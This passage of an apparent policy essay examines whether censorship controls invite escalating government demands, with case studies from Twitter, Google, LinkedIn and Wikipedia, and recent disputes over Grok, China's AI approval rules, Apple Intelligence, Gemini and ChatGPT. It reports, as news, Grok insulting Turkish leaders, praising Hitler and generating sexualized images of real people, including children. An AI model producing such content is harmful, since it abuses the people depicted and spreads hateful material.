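Apple's engraving filter also shows that having the software isn't enough to cause political censorship. Citizen Lab found political terms in the three regions where Beijing had power or claimed sovereignty, but none in Japan, Canada or the United States, where Apple ran the same kind of filter.

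Apple has another filter that replaces swear words with asterisks in the captions of its voice assistant, Siri. Citizen Lab extracted the lists for each language and found no Chinese political terms. Siri's captions are a poor target for a censor because people can't use them to communicate with each other. The filter is also off by default. A control may stay narrow because no government has a use for it, rather than because the company resisted demands to expand it.

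Twitter's tool, which Turkey used against opposition politicians, stayed fairly close to its original purpose in Germany and France for at least eight years. Elmas and colleagues found that the accounts hidden in those two countries mostly seemed to promote white supremacy and hostility to Muslims. The number of hidden accounts rose sharply in 2017, but so did the number of new far-right accounts, and Germany passed a law against online hate speech that June. About 11% of the users censored in Germany were first censored within a month of joining, so the authorities seem to have been reacting to new accounts of a familiar type.

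### What the removal counts include

The number of government demands that companies report is one apparent measure of escalation. Twitter received 108 requests in the first 18 months of its country-level blocking tool, or about 36 per half-year. In the first half of 2020, it received roughly 42,200 and complied with 31.2% of them.

Reddit, which can also restrict a post in one country, reported 110 requests in 2019 and complied with 41, or 37%. The two companies complied at similar rates, but Twitter received hundreds of times as many requests. Twitter mattered far more to politicians, which probably explains most of the difference. The ability to comply clearly doesn't determine how many demands a service receives.

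The published counts also have serious gaps. Two research teams found these by looking for withheld tweets themselves, using a hidden label that Twitter attached to each one listing the countries where it was withheld.

Tanash and colleagues collected 17 million tweets sent from around Istanbul, Ankara and Izmir between October 2014 and January 2015. When they checked the tweets again at least a month later, Twitter had withheld 3,258 of them, or about one in 5,000. They then followed the connections of censored users, because they expected those users' friends and followers to be more likely to be censored too. In this second search, which covered nearly 85,000 users, they found 171,652 withheld tweets. Twitter had reported withholding 2,003 tweets for Turkey in all of 2014.

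Elmas and colleagues covered the whole world over a longer period. They searched the Internet Archive's copy of a random 1% of all tweets from September 2011 to June 2020 and kept everything with the label.

| | Tanash and colleagues | Elmas and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Mostly Turkey, collected 2014–15 | Worldwide, to mid-2020 |
| Withheld tweets found | 171,652 | 583,437 |
| Twitter's own count | 2,003 (for 2014) | 28,370 |
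| Ratio | 86 to 1 | 21 to 1 |

Twitter's counting method seems to explain much of the gap between its figures and those of Tanash and colleagues, who accuse it of radically under-reporting its censorship. When Twitter hid a whole account, it reported one account and apparently left out all the tweets that disappeared with it. Retweets further inflate the researchers' figures, making up 378,286 of the 583,437 tweets in the later study.

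Twitter's count of accounts is harder to defend. It reported 3,215 withheld accounts up to July 2020, while Elmas and colleagues found 4,301 without access to all of Twitter. They inferred some of these by assuming that Twitter had withheld a user's whole account if it had withheld the user's retweet but not the original tweet.

Both studies have sampling biases. The second Turkish search targeted people likely to be censored, so its results don't represent the average user. The 1% sample includes the original tweet with each retweet it captures, so popular tweets are more likely to appear.

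Compliance rates are just as hard to interpret. Tanash and colleagues could check 1,340 Turkish tweets named in published legal notices, and found that Twitter had withheld 1,155 of them, or 86%. That is far above the worldwide rate of 31.2% in 2020. But the archive of notices was incomplete, and Twitter chose what to send to it, so requests that Twitter refused may be missing.

The number of withheld tweets can fall because users censor themselves, even while the blocking tool remains in place. Lantern, which makes software for getting around censorship, summarizes a follow-up study of Turkey after the failed coup of July 2016. The researchers found 142,492 withheld tweets, down 72% from 513,719 in a smaller sample collected before the coup. They attributed about 43% of the drop to people using Twitter less and the rest to self-censorship.

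### Why rising counts don't identify the cause

Twitter's counts start in January 2012, the month the tool launched, so there is no earlier period to compare them with. The company also gave governments a standard way to submit requests. Some officials who would once have complained informally, or not at all, will have started to show up in the figures even though they wanted no more censorship than before.

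The most restrictive governments can be missing from counts of removal requests. China blocks Twitter outright, so it has little reason to ask for the removal of individual posts. If it replaced the block with 10,000 removal requests a year, the count would rise sharply even though Chinese users could then read most of the site.

A comparison with a similar service would help show how much of a rise in government requests country-level blocking could explain. Suppose a service builds the tool and requests to it then rise from 100 to 400 a year, while requests to a similar service without the tool rise from 100 to 300. If the two services would otherwise have followed the same trend, something other than the tool probably accounts for 200 of the extra 300 requests, leaving at most 100 for the tool to explain.

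Çetinkaya and Elmas used this kind of design for a different purpose, to measure how much withholding hurts an account. They compared 197 withheld accounts with 197 others of similar size. In the month after Twitter hid them, the withheld accounts' daily follower gains fell from about 140 to 15, while the comparison accounts' gains fell from 65 to 56. Retweets fell by a quarter for the withheld accounts and stayed flat for the others. The match is rough because it used only follower counts, but the difference is too large for a general slowdown to explain.

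That result also suggests how the tool could create demand. A government that sees withholding reduce a critic's growth by about 90% has good reason to ask again. Testing this would require dated records of requests, including refused ones, from before and after a government's first successful request.

The existing histories offer only partial comparisons. Facebook and Twitter both faced the Turkish government after the 2013 protests. Bulut, a media researcher at Koç University in Istanbul, found Facebook more open to cooperation, while Twitter preferred to negotiate through the law. This difference shows that company policy matters, but the comparison can't isolate the effect of country-level blocking because both companies had that tool.

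Hong Kong offers a partial test of whether an existing control makes the next one easier to add. Apple automatically filtered political content there, and Citizen Lab knew of no other major American technology company that did, although Google, Facebook, Netflix and others operated under the same security law. Apple already had a filtering list for mainland China that it could shorten for Hong Kong, which is consistent with the idea. But Apple also had far more at stake in mainland China than Facebook or Twitter, which China had already blocked, and that could also explain the difference. Telling the two explanations apart would require a company with Apple's exposure to China but no existing list.

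Any such comparison also has to account for companies that drop out. When a service leaves a country, as Google did in China, or is banned there, as X was in Brazil, it stops producing normal request figures. Comparing only the services that stayed would leave out some of the companies most willing to refuse government demands.

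## What happened when companies refused or withdrew

Past refusals by large internet companies provide evidence about whether a developer who refuses to build controls will lose the country's users. The record is skewed towards refusals that ended in a nationwide block, though, because people forget the ones that led to nothing.

### Google's two attempts at Chinese search

For almost six years, Google ran an uncensored Chinese-language search engine from outside China. Elliot Schrage, a Google vice president, told a U.S. House of Representatives hearing in February 2006 that people in China had found it very hard to reach since at least 2002. Google had just responded by launching google.cn, which left out results that Chinese law prohibited and told users when it did so. Google thus adopted a country-specific control after its service had been excluded from China, or at least very poorly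 connected there, as the market-loss reply would predict.

Google had censored google.cn for four years when it announced, in *A new approach to China* (12 January 2010), that it was no longer willing to do so. It cited a cyberattack from China, apparently aimed at the Gmail accounts of human rights activists, and a year of tighter limits on online speech. Those limits included blocks on YouTube and Blogger, which Google also owned, so censoring its search results hadn't protected its other services.

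On 22 March 2010, Google began redirecting google.cn visitors to its uncensored Hong Kong site. An official accused it of violating a "written promise", according to PBS's *Google to Stop Censoring Search Results in China* (2010). By June, officials had told Google they wouldn't renew its licence if the automatic redirect continued, The Independent reported. Google replaced the redirect with a landing page, so users had to click through to the Hong Kong site. China renewed the licence in July and said Google had pledged not to provide "lawbreaking content", Tran (2010) reported for the Associated Press.

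That was a poor compromise for Google. China slowed Google's services for years and blocked them outright in 2014. Google eventually lost the Chinese market because it refused to censor.

In spring 2017, Google started preparing to return to China with a censored search engine, code-named Dragonfly. The Intercept's *Inside Google’s Effort to Develop a Censored Search Engine in China* (2018) describes the project. Engineers sampled searches from 265.com, a Chinese web directory that Google owned, and checked which of the resulting websites the national firewall blocked. They compiled a list of thousands of banned sites, which the new search engine would remove from the first page of results. It would return no results for some sensitive searches.

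Google could therefore work out much of the government's blacklist without asking for it. According to internal documents, a joint venture with another company, presumably a Chinese one, could also blacklist sites and searches. One source thought the partner could probably add terms without Google's approval, but couldn't confirm this. If the source was right, Google would have given the partner control over what the tool censored, and any promise to resist wider demands would have meant almost nothing.

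Most employees learned about Dragonfly from the press, and many were furious. In July 2019 a Google executive told a Senate committee that the company had "terminated" it (Office of Senator Josh Hawley, *Senator Hawley Grills Google Exec During Judiciary Committee Hearing*, 2019). When BuzzFeed News asked whether this ruled out a censored search app in future, a spokesperson said only that Google had no plans to launch search in China and was not working on it. A company's managers can evidently reverse a refusal if they change their minds.

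### LinkedIn's seven years of compliance

LinkedIn, which Microsoft now owns, tried complying instead. In 2014 it launched a Chinese version built around the government's requirements for social media (Global Voices, 2021). By 2021 it was the last American-owned social platform still operating in China.

Chinese officials had been pressing LinkedIn to moderate content more strictly since March 2021, Fortune (2021) reported, and several American journalists had found their profiles blocked in China. In October LinkedIn announced that it would close the Chinese version of its site, citing "greater compliance requirements". The site had 54 million users in China, according to McGregor (2021). LinkedIn replaced it with a jobs app that had no social feed and no way to share articles, and in 2023 decided to close that too, Fortune (2023) reported.

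Compliance kept LinkedIn in China for seven years, but the demands kept growing after it had built the control, which fits the critics' prediction fairly well. However, Beijing was cracking down on the whole technology sector in 2021, including Chinese companies, and would probably have asked LinkedIn for more anyway. LinkedIn also admitted that the social side of the site had never done as well as the job listings, which made it easier to leave.

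### Bans that ended

Turkey's block of Wikipedia began with a demand about two pages on the country's role in the Syrian civil war. According to the Turkish Constitutional Court's ruling in *Wikimedia Foundation Inc. and Others* (2019), officials wanted the pages removed or, failing that, blocked. If neither happened, they wanted the whole site blocked. Wikipedia's encryption made it impossible to block single pages, so Turkey blocked the whole site on 29 April 2017.

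The Wikimedia Foundation, which runs Wikipedia, challenged the block in court and won. The judges found that officials had shown no urgent need for it and that an indefinite ban on an entire site was disproportionate. They also noted that almost all the sources cited in the two pages were still online in Turkey. The OSCE (2020), a European security organization, confirmed that a lower court lifted the ban on 15 January 2020.

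The foundation didn't give in, but the two pages still became less objectionable to the Turkish government. After the block, volunteer editors rewrote them and removed claims they considered unreliable, including much of the material about Turkish support for radical groups. The Constitutional Court's ruling left the blocking law in place. *Why the Turkish Constitutional Court's Wikipedia Decision is No Reason to Celebrate*, published on Verfassungsblog, called the optimism that followed the ruling unwarranted and noted that even Wikimedia's lawyer sounded guarded.

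Nigeria suspended Twitter in June 2021, days after Twitter deleted a post in which President Muhammadu Buhari appeared to threaten separatists. The government restored access in January 2022, saying Twitter had agreed to register a company in Nigeria, appoint a representative and pay local taxes.

In Brazil, X refused Supreme Court orders to block certain accounts, then closed its office, leaving it without the legal representative Brazilian law requires. Justice Alexandre de Moraes banned X on 30 August 2024. To have the ban lifted, X blocked the accounts, named a representative and paid millions of dollars in fines.

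| Case | Main demand | Length of exclusion | Who yielded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google search, China | Censor results | Slowed from 2010, blocked from 2014 | Google dropped its redirect but didn't resume censoring |
| LinkedIn, China | Stricter moderation | Permanent since 2021, by its own choice | Neither; LinkedIn left |
| Wikipedia, Turkey | Remove two pages | 991 days | The government, on a court's orders |
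| Twitter, Nigeria | A local company, representative and taxes | 222 days | Twitter, by the government's account |
| X, Brazil | Block accounts and name a representative | 39 days | X |

A country-level blocking tool doesn't protect a company that won't use it as the government wants. Twitter already had one when Nigeria and Brazil imposed their bans, and both disputes were about whether the company would answer to local authorities.

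Wikipedia is the only case in the table where the missing tool clearly mattered, and the only one where the government lost. Twitter's 2014 block in Turkey ended in court as well. Google and LinkedIn had no comparable court to turn to in China. Five cases are too few to prove much, but they suggest a developer should consider a country's courts as well as its market size before assuming a ban would be permanent.

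### Refusals that cost little

Well-known bans, such as those in Brazil and Nigeria, make refusal look much more dangerous than it usually is. In the first half of 2020, Twitter left about 29,000 removal requests unfulfilled, and hardly any of those can have led to a national ban. Many were probably badly drafted or unimportant to the government that sent them, so the figure doesn't show that a company can safely refuse a demand that matters to a president.

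Even in China, companies had some choice in how far they complied. Yahoo signed a Chinese industry pledge on internet content that the law didn't require it to sign. Microsoft and Google were also operating in the country but hadn't signed when Human Rights Watch examined their conduct in 2006. Its report, *Race to the Bottom*, also found that Yahoo's Chinese search engine censored about as heavily as Baidu, the largest domestic one, and much more heavily than Microsoft's MSN or Google. All three American companies faced the same government at the same time, so at least part of the difference must have come from the companies.

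Some companies also avoided demands by not offering a service. Google kept Gmail and its blogging service out of China so that it would hold no personal data there for the police to request, and China still let it run google.cn.

Governments sometimes give up as well. According to the Open Technology Fund, which supports tools for getting around censorship, Vietnam found it futile to block Facebook because too many people had learned to evade the block.

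### What a ban does to users

China blocked Instagram on 29 September 2014, three days after large protests began in Hong Kong. The political scientists William Hobbs and Margaret Roberts used the sudden block to study what people do when they lose a service they like.

Researchers collected 419,279 Instagram posts from September and October 2014 that users had tagged with a location in mainland China. After China blocked Instagram, anyone posting from there needed a VPN or something similar. The number of people in the sample posting each day fell from 6,368 to 3,376, about 53% of the earlier figure.

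Many of them had apparently just got their first VPN. One VPN app went from 1,229th to sixth in China's iPhone download rankings overnight. New Twitter accounts on the mainland rose by more than 600%, even though China had blocked Twitter since 2009. Twitter use didn't jump in Hong Kong, which suggests mainland users were reacting to the Instagram block, not the protests. Views of blocked Chinese-language Wikipedia pages also rose, including pages about the 1989 Tiananmen crackdown.

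Hobbs and Roberts call this a gateway effect. Somebody installs a VPN to keep looking at photos and finds that it also opens everything else the government has banned. They looked for a lasting effect in July 2017, when the dissident Liu Xiaobo died. About six times as many people had joined Twitter in the week after the Instagram block as in a normal week, and that group included about three times as many users who discussed his death. Each of them was therefore about half as likely to discuss it as someone who had joined in a normal week, but the total number who did was still higher.

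A gateway effect is not a good reason to welcome a ban. Nearly half of the Instagram users in the sample disappeared, and people who tag their location may not be typical of other users. Hobbs and Roberts expect the effect mainly when a block is sudden, the service is hard to replace and the government rarely punishes evasion. Google's decline was gradual, and years of slow service gave people time to move to Baidu. A crisis can have a similar effect without a new ban. Chang, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *COVID-19 increased censorship circumvention and access to sensitive topics in China*, found that the pandemic also led people to political information unrelated to it.

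A VPN may not restore full access to a blocked service. NetBlocks (2020) noted that during the Turkish ban, people could read Wikipedia through a VPN but not edit it, because Wikipedia's own defenses against vandalism stopped them.

Many people with uncensored access also don't use it to read about politics. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, tested this with a field experiment on university students in Beijing. They randomly assigned 1,400 students either to ordinary censored internet or to free tools for getting around the censorship (Stanford Center on China's Economy and Institutions, *Does Bypassing Internet Censorship in China Change Individual Beliefs, Attitudes, and Behaviors?*). They temporarily encouraged some of the students with the tools to read foreign news, and followed all the students for 18 months.

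Access alone did not lead students to seek out politically sensitive information, but access combined with encouragement did, and the habit lasted after the encouragement ended. According to Lantern, the encouragement ran for four months and consisted of a $2.50 reward for each quiz that required a visit to the New York Times' Chinese edition. By the end, 23% of the newly exposed students were paying $4.50 a month of their own money to keep their access.

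The students who read more also became more pessimistic about China's economy, more skeptical of the government and more likely to plan on leaving the country, according to a summary by the American Economic Association. They passed on only a little of what they learned to other students, so Chen and Yang concluded that the censorship system could survive even if many people had uncensored access.

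Both sides can use these results. If most people rarely look for political information, a censored search engine gives them nearly everything they want, and withdrawing it hurts them for little gain. But the experiment also shows that a little encouragement can change what people read and believe for a long time, and a censored service will never provide it.

A company's withdrawal can also cause losses unrelated to politics. Business strategy researchers Yanfeng Zheng and Qinyu Wang compared inventors in mainland China with inventors in nearby regions that kept Google. They reported that after Google left, mainland inventors drew on a narrower range of knowledge and their inventions became less valuable. A censored Google would presumably have avoided most of that loss, since few engineers need politically sensitive search results for their work. The comparison depends on inventors in both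 places otherwise following similar trends, which is hard to guarantee in an economy changing as fast as China's.

### Is it better to stay?

At the 2006 House hearing, technology companies argued that Chinese users were better off if they stayed in China. Schrage said Google could give those users better results for all but a "handful" of politically sensitive searches. Microsoft's Jack Krumholtz argued that Chinese people would lose the most if companies withdrew. Yahoo's lawyer Michael Callahan supported the case with two examples. He said news of the respiratory disease SARS had spread online in 2002 while state media said little, and that online anger over a young man's death in police custody had led China to abolish the law used to detain him.

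Chris Smith, the congressman who chaired the hearing, thought the few missing results mattered most. When he searched for Tiananmen Square, the American version of Google showed the 1989 killings, while google.cn showed smiling visitors. He also searched google.cn for the UN's investigator on torture, who had just published a scathing report on China, and got a state newspaper's story about the investigator's wish to visit Guantánamo. By removing the other results, Google had left users with the government's account, although it had written no propaganda itself.

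The complicity argument is strongest when a company helps the police find someone. Yahoo gave Chinese authorities information about the journalist Shi Tao, whom they then imprisoned. Callahan said that Yahoo hadn't known what the investigation was about and that its local staff could have gone to prison for refusing. Human Rights Watch counted four government critics whom China convicted after Yahoo handed over their data. Giving other users access to everyday information such as weather reports doesn't make up for that from the prisoner's point of view. However, this is more an argument against storing users' data in China than against operating there, and Google addressed much of it by keeping Gmail out of the country.

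Sources also disagreed about how much leverage companies had. The Committee to Protect Journalists' *CPJ urges Internet companies to put principles before profits in China* (2006) argued that Western companies could use their superior technology and market dominance to resist. Krumholtz replied that this ignored the realities of business, since no government would let a company decide which of its laws to follow. The differences that Human Rights Watch found between Yahoo and its rivals suggest he was too pessimistic about small concessions. But he seems to have been right about the larger question, since Chinese officials treated self-censorship as non-negotiable in 2010 even for Google, the world's leading search company.

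Staying can also lend a government legitimacy. A foreign brand on a censored service makes the censorship look normal, and other governments can cite the arrangement when they want the same. Some of that harm falls on people in other countries, who gain nothing from the partial access. At the hearing, the companies argued almost entirely about Chinese users, so they largely left this objection unanswered.

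### How AI changes the choice

OpenAI has never offered ChatGPT in mainland China, and in 2024 it began cutting off developers there. Both were its own decisions. China also blocks ChatGPT and makes public chatbots go through a government review, so OpenAI probably couldn't enter on its own terms if it wanted to. But because it isn't trying, its absence doesn't show what a company loses by refusing to censor. Chinese demands also give OpenAI little reason to build controls, because it has no Chinese revenue from ChatGPT to protect. The argument that refusal means losing a market has to rest on places like the UAE, where OpenAI does business and wants to do more.

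Governments can exclude a chatbot. Italy suspended ChatGPT in 2023, and other governments have blocked Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's xAI.

Domestic models make such threats more credible. A government that blocks a popular service annoys its own citizens, which gives the company some leverage, but the government loses much less if people can immediately switch to a good local chatbot. The gateway effect should also be weaker, because fewer people will bother with a VPN. But users with a decent substitute also lose less when a foreign developer leaves, so the humanitarian case for staying weakens as the commercial threat grows. If the substitute is heavily censored, what they lose is mainly the foreign model's answers about politics.

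Refusing may not prevent a censored chatbot when a developer's model is openly downloadable, because a ministry can download the model and have a local contractor fine-tune it without the developer's consent. Refusing still keeps the developer's staff and name out of the project, which matters for complicity. Downloadable models also let someone with a powerful enough computer keep using an unmodified copy after a ban, without a VPN once the file is on the machine.

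Chen and Yang's students had to decide to visit a foreign news site. A chatbot user might ask why a relative's generation never talks about 1989, or why a factory closed, and get politically sensitive facts in the answer without looking for them. Nobody has run their experiment with chatbots, but if uncensored answers have the same effect as the quizzes did, censoring a chatbot would keep more from ordinary users than censoring a search engine does. The case for offering a censored chatbot instead of none would then be weaker than the case for google.cn was.

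## What governments have asked of AI developers

In most known cases, a government made its demand before the AI developer had a control that could meet it. The critics' argument is mainly about what happens afterwards, so the most useful cases are those with known dates for the demand, the control and any later widening. The best-dated cases involve Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI and built into X.

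### Turkey and Grok's posts

Grok replies publicly to X users who mention it in a public post. In July 2025 xAI temporarily loosened Grok's filters on politically sensitive topics, and Grok began producing profanity about President Erdoğan and Mustafa Kemal Atatürk, the founder of modern Turkey. On 9 July an Ankara court ordered about 50 of Grok's posts blocked. Global Voices' *Turkey becomes the first to censor AI chatbot Grok* (2025) calls this the first official censorship of Grok. The Star's *Turkey blocks X's Grok content for alleged insults to Erdogan, religious values* (2025) adds that prosecutors opened an investigation.

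According to bianet's *Turkish court orders access ban on Grok's X account*, X removed some of the posts and hid others only in Turkey. The removals can't all be attributed to the court, because xAI was already deleting posts and tightening its filters after Grok praised Adolf Hitler.

X had been able to hide posts by country since 2012, before this demand. But the tool only works on posts that Grok has already written, so hiding 50 insults doesn't stop the model from writing another the next day. Albergotti expects governments to find AI models much harder to control than social media, and this is one reason why.

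Two months later, Turkey issued another order, to block Grok's whole X account on grounds of national security and public order. The block would have stopped people in Turkey from getting answers by mentioning Grok in a post, though they could still have used the chatbot inside X. Nazli (2025), in *Turkey blocks access to Grok’s X account*, reported on 11 September that the order hadn't yet taken effect. According to bianet, X hadn't carried out an earlier ban order from the July investigation either.

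Turkey's demands grew quickly, from 50 posts to an entire account, but there is no sign that X's compliance grew with them. X was able to hide accounts, as it had done with that of Istanbul's mayor that spring. It isn't known why X held back over Grok. Grok told Global Voices that its creators would probably comply "just enough" to keep it running, but a chatbot's guess isn't evidence of its developer's legal strategy.

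### Malaysia and Indonesia block Grok

The next dispute was about sexual abuse. In late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photo of a real person and have it generate an image of that person undressed. Some of the victims were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more.

The main events took less than a month:

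| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 and 9 January | X replies to Malaysia's communications regulator |
| 10 January | Indonesia blocks Grok |
| 11 January | Malaysia blocks Grok |
| 12 January | Britain opens an investigation into X |
| 14 January | X announces technical limits, some of them by location |
| 21 January | X meets Malaysian officials |
| 23 January | Malaysia restores access |
| 1 February | Indonesia announces a conditional return |

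In its two replies to Malaysia, X relied on users to report bad images. Marketing-Interactive quotes the regulator's objection that this ignored the risks in Grok's design. *Grok blocked in Malaysia and Indonesia as sexual deepfake scandal builds* (Ng and Tarigan, 2026) describes the two countries as the first to block the chatbot.

On 14 January, X announced two controls on Grok. The Grok account would no longer edit photos of real people to put them in revealing clothing, and this applied to all users. X would also geo-block the generation of new images of real people in bikinis or underwear, but only "in those jurisdictions where it's illegal", according to the statement quoted by DW.

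The limits didn't work well at first. *Grok blocked from undressing images with AI in places where it's illegal* (Kurtenbach, 2026) reports that the Associated Press tried Grok the next morning and found that a free account in California could still generate images of people in bikinis. Free users could also still edit images with a button on X and through Grok's website and app, even though xAI had said that only paying subscribers could.

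Even so, the governments clearly made their demands first, and X went from relying on user reports to announcing technical limits in a week. In the cost model from earlier, this looks like a case where the threat was large and the control was easy to build, or at least to announce. Not having the control in advance didn't protect X from the demand.

The governments intervened because the control was missing. Vergnolle cites internal documents suggesting that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, and argues that xAI had removed its guardrails or never built them. This counts against the premise that governments are less likely to make demands of a company that has built no controls. A critic could reasonably reply that the premise only concerned the censorship of lawful speech. Few people would accept a lack of controls as an excuse for producing abuse images.

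It is much harder to say which government's threat worked. By 14 January the EU was also looking into X, France and India had issued warnings, and California announced its own investigation the same day. The two national blocks were also fairly easy to get around. They worked through the domain name system, which translates web addresses into the numbers computers use, and eWeek's *Grok AI Still Works in Indonesia and Malaysia Despite Ban* reports that people did so with a VPN or a change of settings.

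Bernama's *MCMC Lifts Temporary Access Restriction On Grok* (2026) reports that Malaysia lifted its block on Grok after X confirmed that it had put safeguards in place. Malaysia said it would keep monitoring the service, according to the same report. Indonesia asked for more in writing, and X sent the communications minister a letter promising stronger technical safeguards, limits on some features, tighter internal policies and a procedure for handling incidents.

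An Indonesian official, Alexander Sabar, called the letter "a basis for evaluation, not the end of supervision" and said the ministry could block Grok again. ANTARA's *Indonesia allows Grok AI reopening under strict conditions* also quotes him as saying full compliance with Indonesian regulations was mandatory. Those regulations cover far more than sexual images, and include the rule against content that causes "community anxiety", which EFF pointed to in the Apple dispute. The terms of Grok's return therefore leave room for later political demands, although the published accounts of the deal mention none.

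### Britain's requests grow

In Britain, a control on Grok clearly widened after xAI had built it. Ofcom (2026), the British media regulator, opened its investigation into X on 12 January. It said it couldn't investigate the creation of illegal images on the standalone Grok service because of gaps in how the Online Safety Act covers chatbots.

Ofcom got xAI to change standalone Grok through what the regulator calls "engagement". According to Ofcom's update of 14 October, the changes came in two stages. Around January, xAI stopped people from using the service to generate or view images of real people in revealing clothes. Later the company, by then called SpaceXAI, stopped anyone with a British internet address from generating, viewing or sharing pornographic content with Grok's image tools. It also stopped its companion chatbots, such as "Ani", from having sexually explicit conversations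 with British users.

The restrictions expanded over nine months. The first protected people whose photos others were misusing, and the later ones also cover invented people and text. Ofcom's stated reason changed too, from protecting the people in the pictures to protecting children who might see them. But the image restriction, as Ofcom describes it, applies to everyone at a British address, including adults, who may legally look at pornography.

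The first control probably did not cause the second. Ofcom has been pressing all kinds of pornography services to keep children out, and in September 2026 it opened an investigation into the age checks of Pornhub's owner. It would almost certainly have wanted the same from Grok even without the January restrictions. Those restrictions may have made the request harder to refuse, because SpaceXAI could no longer claim that filtering Grok's images was impractical. But the capability argument depends on whether the company extended its earlier filter or built a new one, and Ofcom doesn't say which it did.

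Ofcom is still discussing with SpaceXAI how far the Act applies to standalone Grok, so the company agreed to these restrictions before anyone had settled whether the law required them. If a regulator can get that much by asking, the statute's limits are a poor guide to how far a control might go. But Ofcom published what it had asked for, which lets people in Britain object.

In May 2026, X made another set of promises in Britain, including one to restrict British access to accounts run by terrorist groups that the country has banned, as News4JAX's *UK media regulator says X promises to crack down* (2026) reports. *X commitments on illegal content separate from Grok probe, UK regulator says* (Figueiredo, 2026) reports that these promises are separate from the regulator's investigation into Grok over sexual images. The regulator, Ofcom, linked its concern to recent attacks on British Jews,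 including one at a Manchester synagogue. X had been hiding accounts by country for over a decade, so it didn't need anything it had built for Grok to restrict these accounts.

The EU responded with a law banning AI systems that make sexualized deepfakes of real people without their consent. The ban took effect on 2 December 2026. The Greek edition of HuffPost traces it to the Grok scandal and reports that the European Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta to make sure no banned app was still available through their services. Restrictions on these deepfakes have thus spread from one chatbot to a whole category of software.

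Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it could have enforced the existing ones. X had filed three annual risk reports under the EU's Digital Services Act without assessing Grok, and one of them rated the spread of child abuse material as a low risk. The Commission's investigation of X was still open in early December.

### China's approval system

China imposes content rules on AI developers in advance, rather than after a scandal. Its Interim Measures for generative AI, in force since 15 August 2023, apply to services offered to the public in mainland China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values" and must not produce content that incites subversion or damages the country's image. Investor.bg's *Китайските AI чатботове цензурират политически чувствителни въпроси* summarizes the rules and reports that services capable of "social mobilization" must pass a security assessment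 and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

A technical standard from February 2024 turns this into numbers. It lists 31 risks, from subversion to copyright infringement, and tells a provider how to test for them before applying for approval:

- The provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions covering all of the risks. In a sample of the answers, at least 90% must be acceptable.
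- At least 500 further questions are ones the model should refuse. It must refuse at least 95% of them.
- Another 500 or more are questions the model should answer, and it may refuse no more than 5% of those.

With 500 questions in each of the last two sets, the model could wrongly answer 25 and wrongly refuse 25 and still pass. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass simply by making the model refuse to discuss politics. The model has to give answers that the authorities will accept, which pushes developers beyond blocking content and towards adopting the government's line.

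The standard also recommends a list of at least 10,000 blocked keywords, updated weekly, and monthly updates to the question banks. Routine updates can therefore extend censorship to a newly sensitive name or topic within a week, without a new law or a dispute with the company.

China's 2023 rules also require a provider that finds someone using its service for illegal activity to keep records and report the activity to the authorities. Chinese law has required both filtering and reporting from the beginning.

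China is weak evidence on whether one control leads to another, because the state wanted a broad system and ordered it before most of the services had launched. It does show how far a government will go when a company cannot realistically refuse. Researchers who tested Chinese models found many refusals and evasions on political questions, though according to Investor.bg they warned that the training data may explain some of the difference.

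### Apple's arrangement with Alibaba

Apple faced these rules when it wanted to offer Apple Intelligence, its set of AI features, on iPhones in mainland China. Elsewhere, Apple Intelligence passes some requests to ChatGPT, which isn't available in mainland China. The 2024 standard also requires a provider that builds on another company's model to choose one that has been through the official filing process.

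In February 2025 Alibaba's chairman, Joe Tsai, confirmed that Apple would work with his company. Bloomberg reported that Apple planned to run its own models on the phone and use Alibaba software to filter their output as the government required.

Alibaba was to supply that layer, so it would presumably write the updates, and as a Chinese company it would find an official's request to change it very hard to refuse. The two companies haven't published their terms, so outsiders can't tell whether Apple could inspect or reject an update. If it couldn't, Apple would have the same problem as Google with its partner in the Dragonfly project.

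This is also the closest an AI product has come to Apple's abandoned photo scanner, since the checking would happen on the user's device against targets that someone else supplies. But Alibaba's layer was reportedly meant to filter answers, not to report anyone.

The rules were already in force when Apple began looking for a partner, so the demand clearly came before the control. Apple hoped to launch in 2025 but had not launched in mainland China by the end of that year. The Financial Times reported in June 2025 that the internet regulator was delaying the application amid the trade dispute with the United States. A company can therefore agree to build the filter and still have to wait to enter the market, which the reply about market loss tends to overlook. Because of the delay, there was also no working filter whose growth anyone could track.

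### India asks for permission, then backs down

In February 2024 a user asked Google's Gemini chatbot whether Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, was a fascist. Gemini replied that some experts had described his policies that way. A junior technology minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said publicly that the answer violated Indian law.

On 1 March India's technology ministry sent platforms an advisory telling them to get the government's explicit permission before offering "under-tested" or unreliable AI models there. Founders and investors objected strongly, and it was very unclear whether an advisory could impose such a requirement. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that asked companies to label unreliable models instead of seeking permission.

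The government made its demand before Google had any known filter for questions about Modi, and dropped the most ambitious part within two weeks. Google restricted Gemini's answers about elections in India that month. In December 2023, before the argument about Modi, Google had already announced that it would limit election questions, so the restriction wasn't simply a concession to the minister.

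India's later rules are binding and deal mainly with deepfakes. Since 20 February 2026, platforms have had to label realistic AI-generated images, audio and video. The same rules give platforms three hours, down from 36, to remove unlawful content after an official order.

The labels are a fairly modest demand. The three-hour deadline could matter more for political speech, because it applies to unlawful content in general and leaves a company almost no time to check whether an order is justified. The deadline is an escalation in the law, but nothing suggests that India noticed a control some AI developer had built and asked for more of it.

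### Italy's privacy order

Italy's suspension of ChatGPT in 2023 was a dispute about privacy, although it often appears in lists of AI censorship. On 30 March, the Italian data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing the data of people in Italy. Its main concerns were a recent data leak, the legal basis for collecting people's data to train the model, ChatGPT's false statements about individuals, and the lack of an age check.

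OpenAI responded by switching off ChatGPT in Italy. It could do this overnight because it could already block users by country. It restored access on 28 April after adding an age check, clearer privacy information and a form for objecting to the use of personal data in training.

OpenAI offered the form to people across Europe, although the measure began with a demand from Italy. This expansion fits the definition of escalation used here, but most of those users benefited from it, so not every expansion is a harm.

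The authority used its powers again in January 2025, against the Chinese chatbot DeepSeek, whose makers had told the authority that European law didn't apply to them. The authority had already learned that it could act quickly against a chatbot, and that experience didn't depend on anything DeepSeek had built.

### A senator's complaint about Gemma

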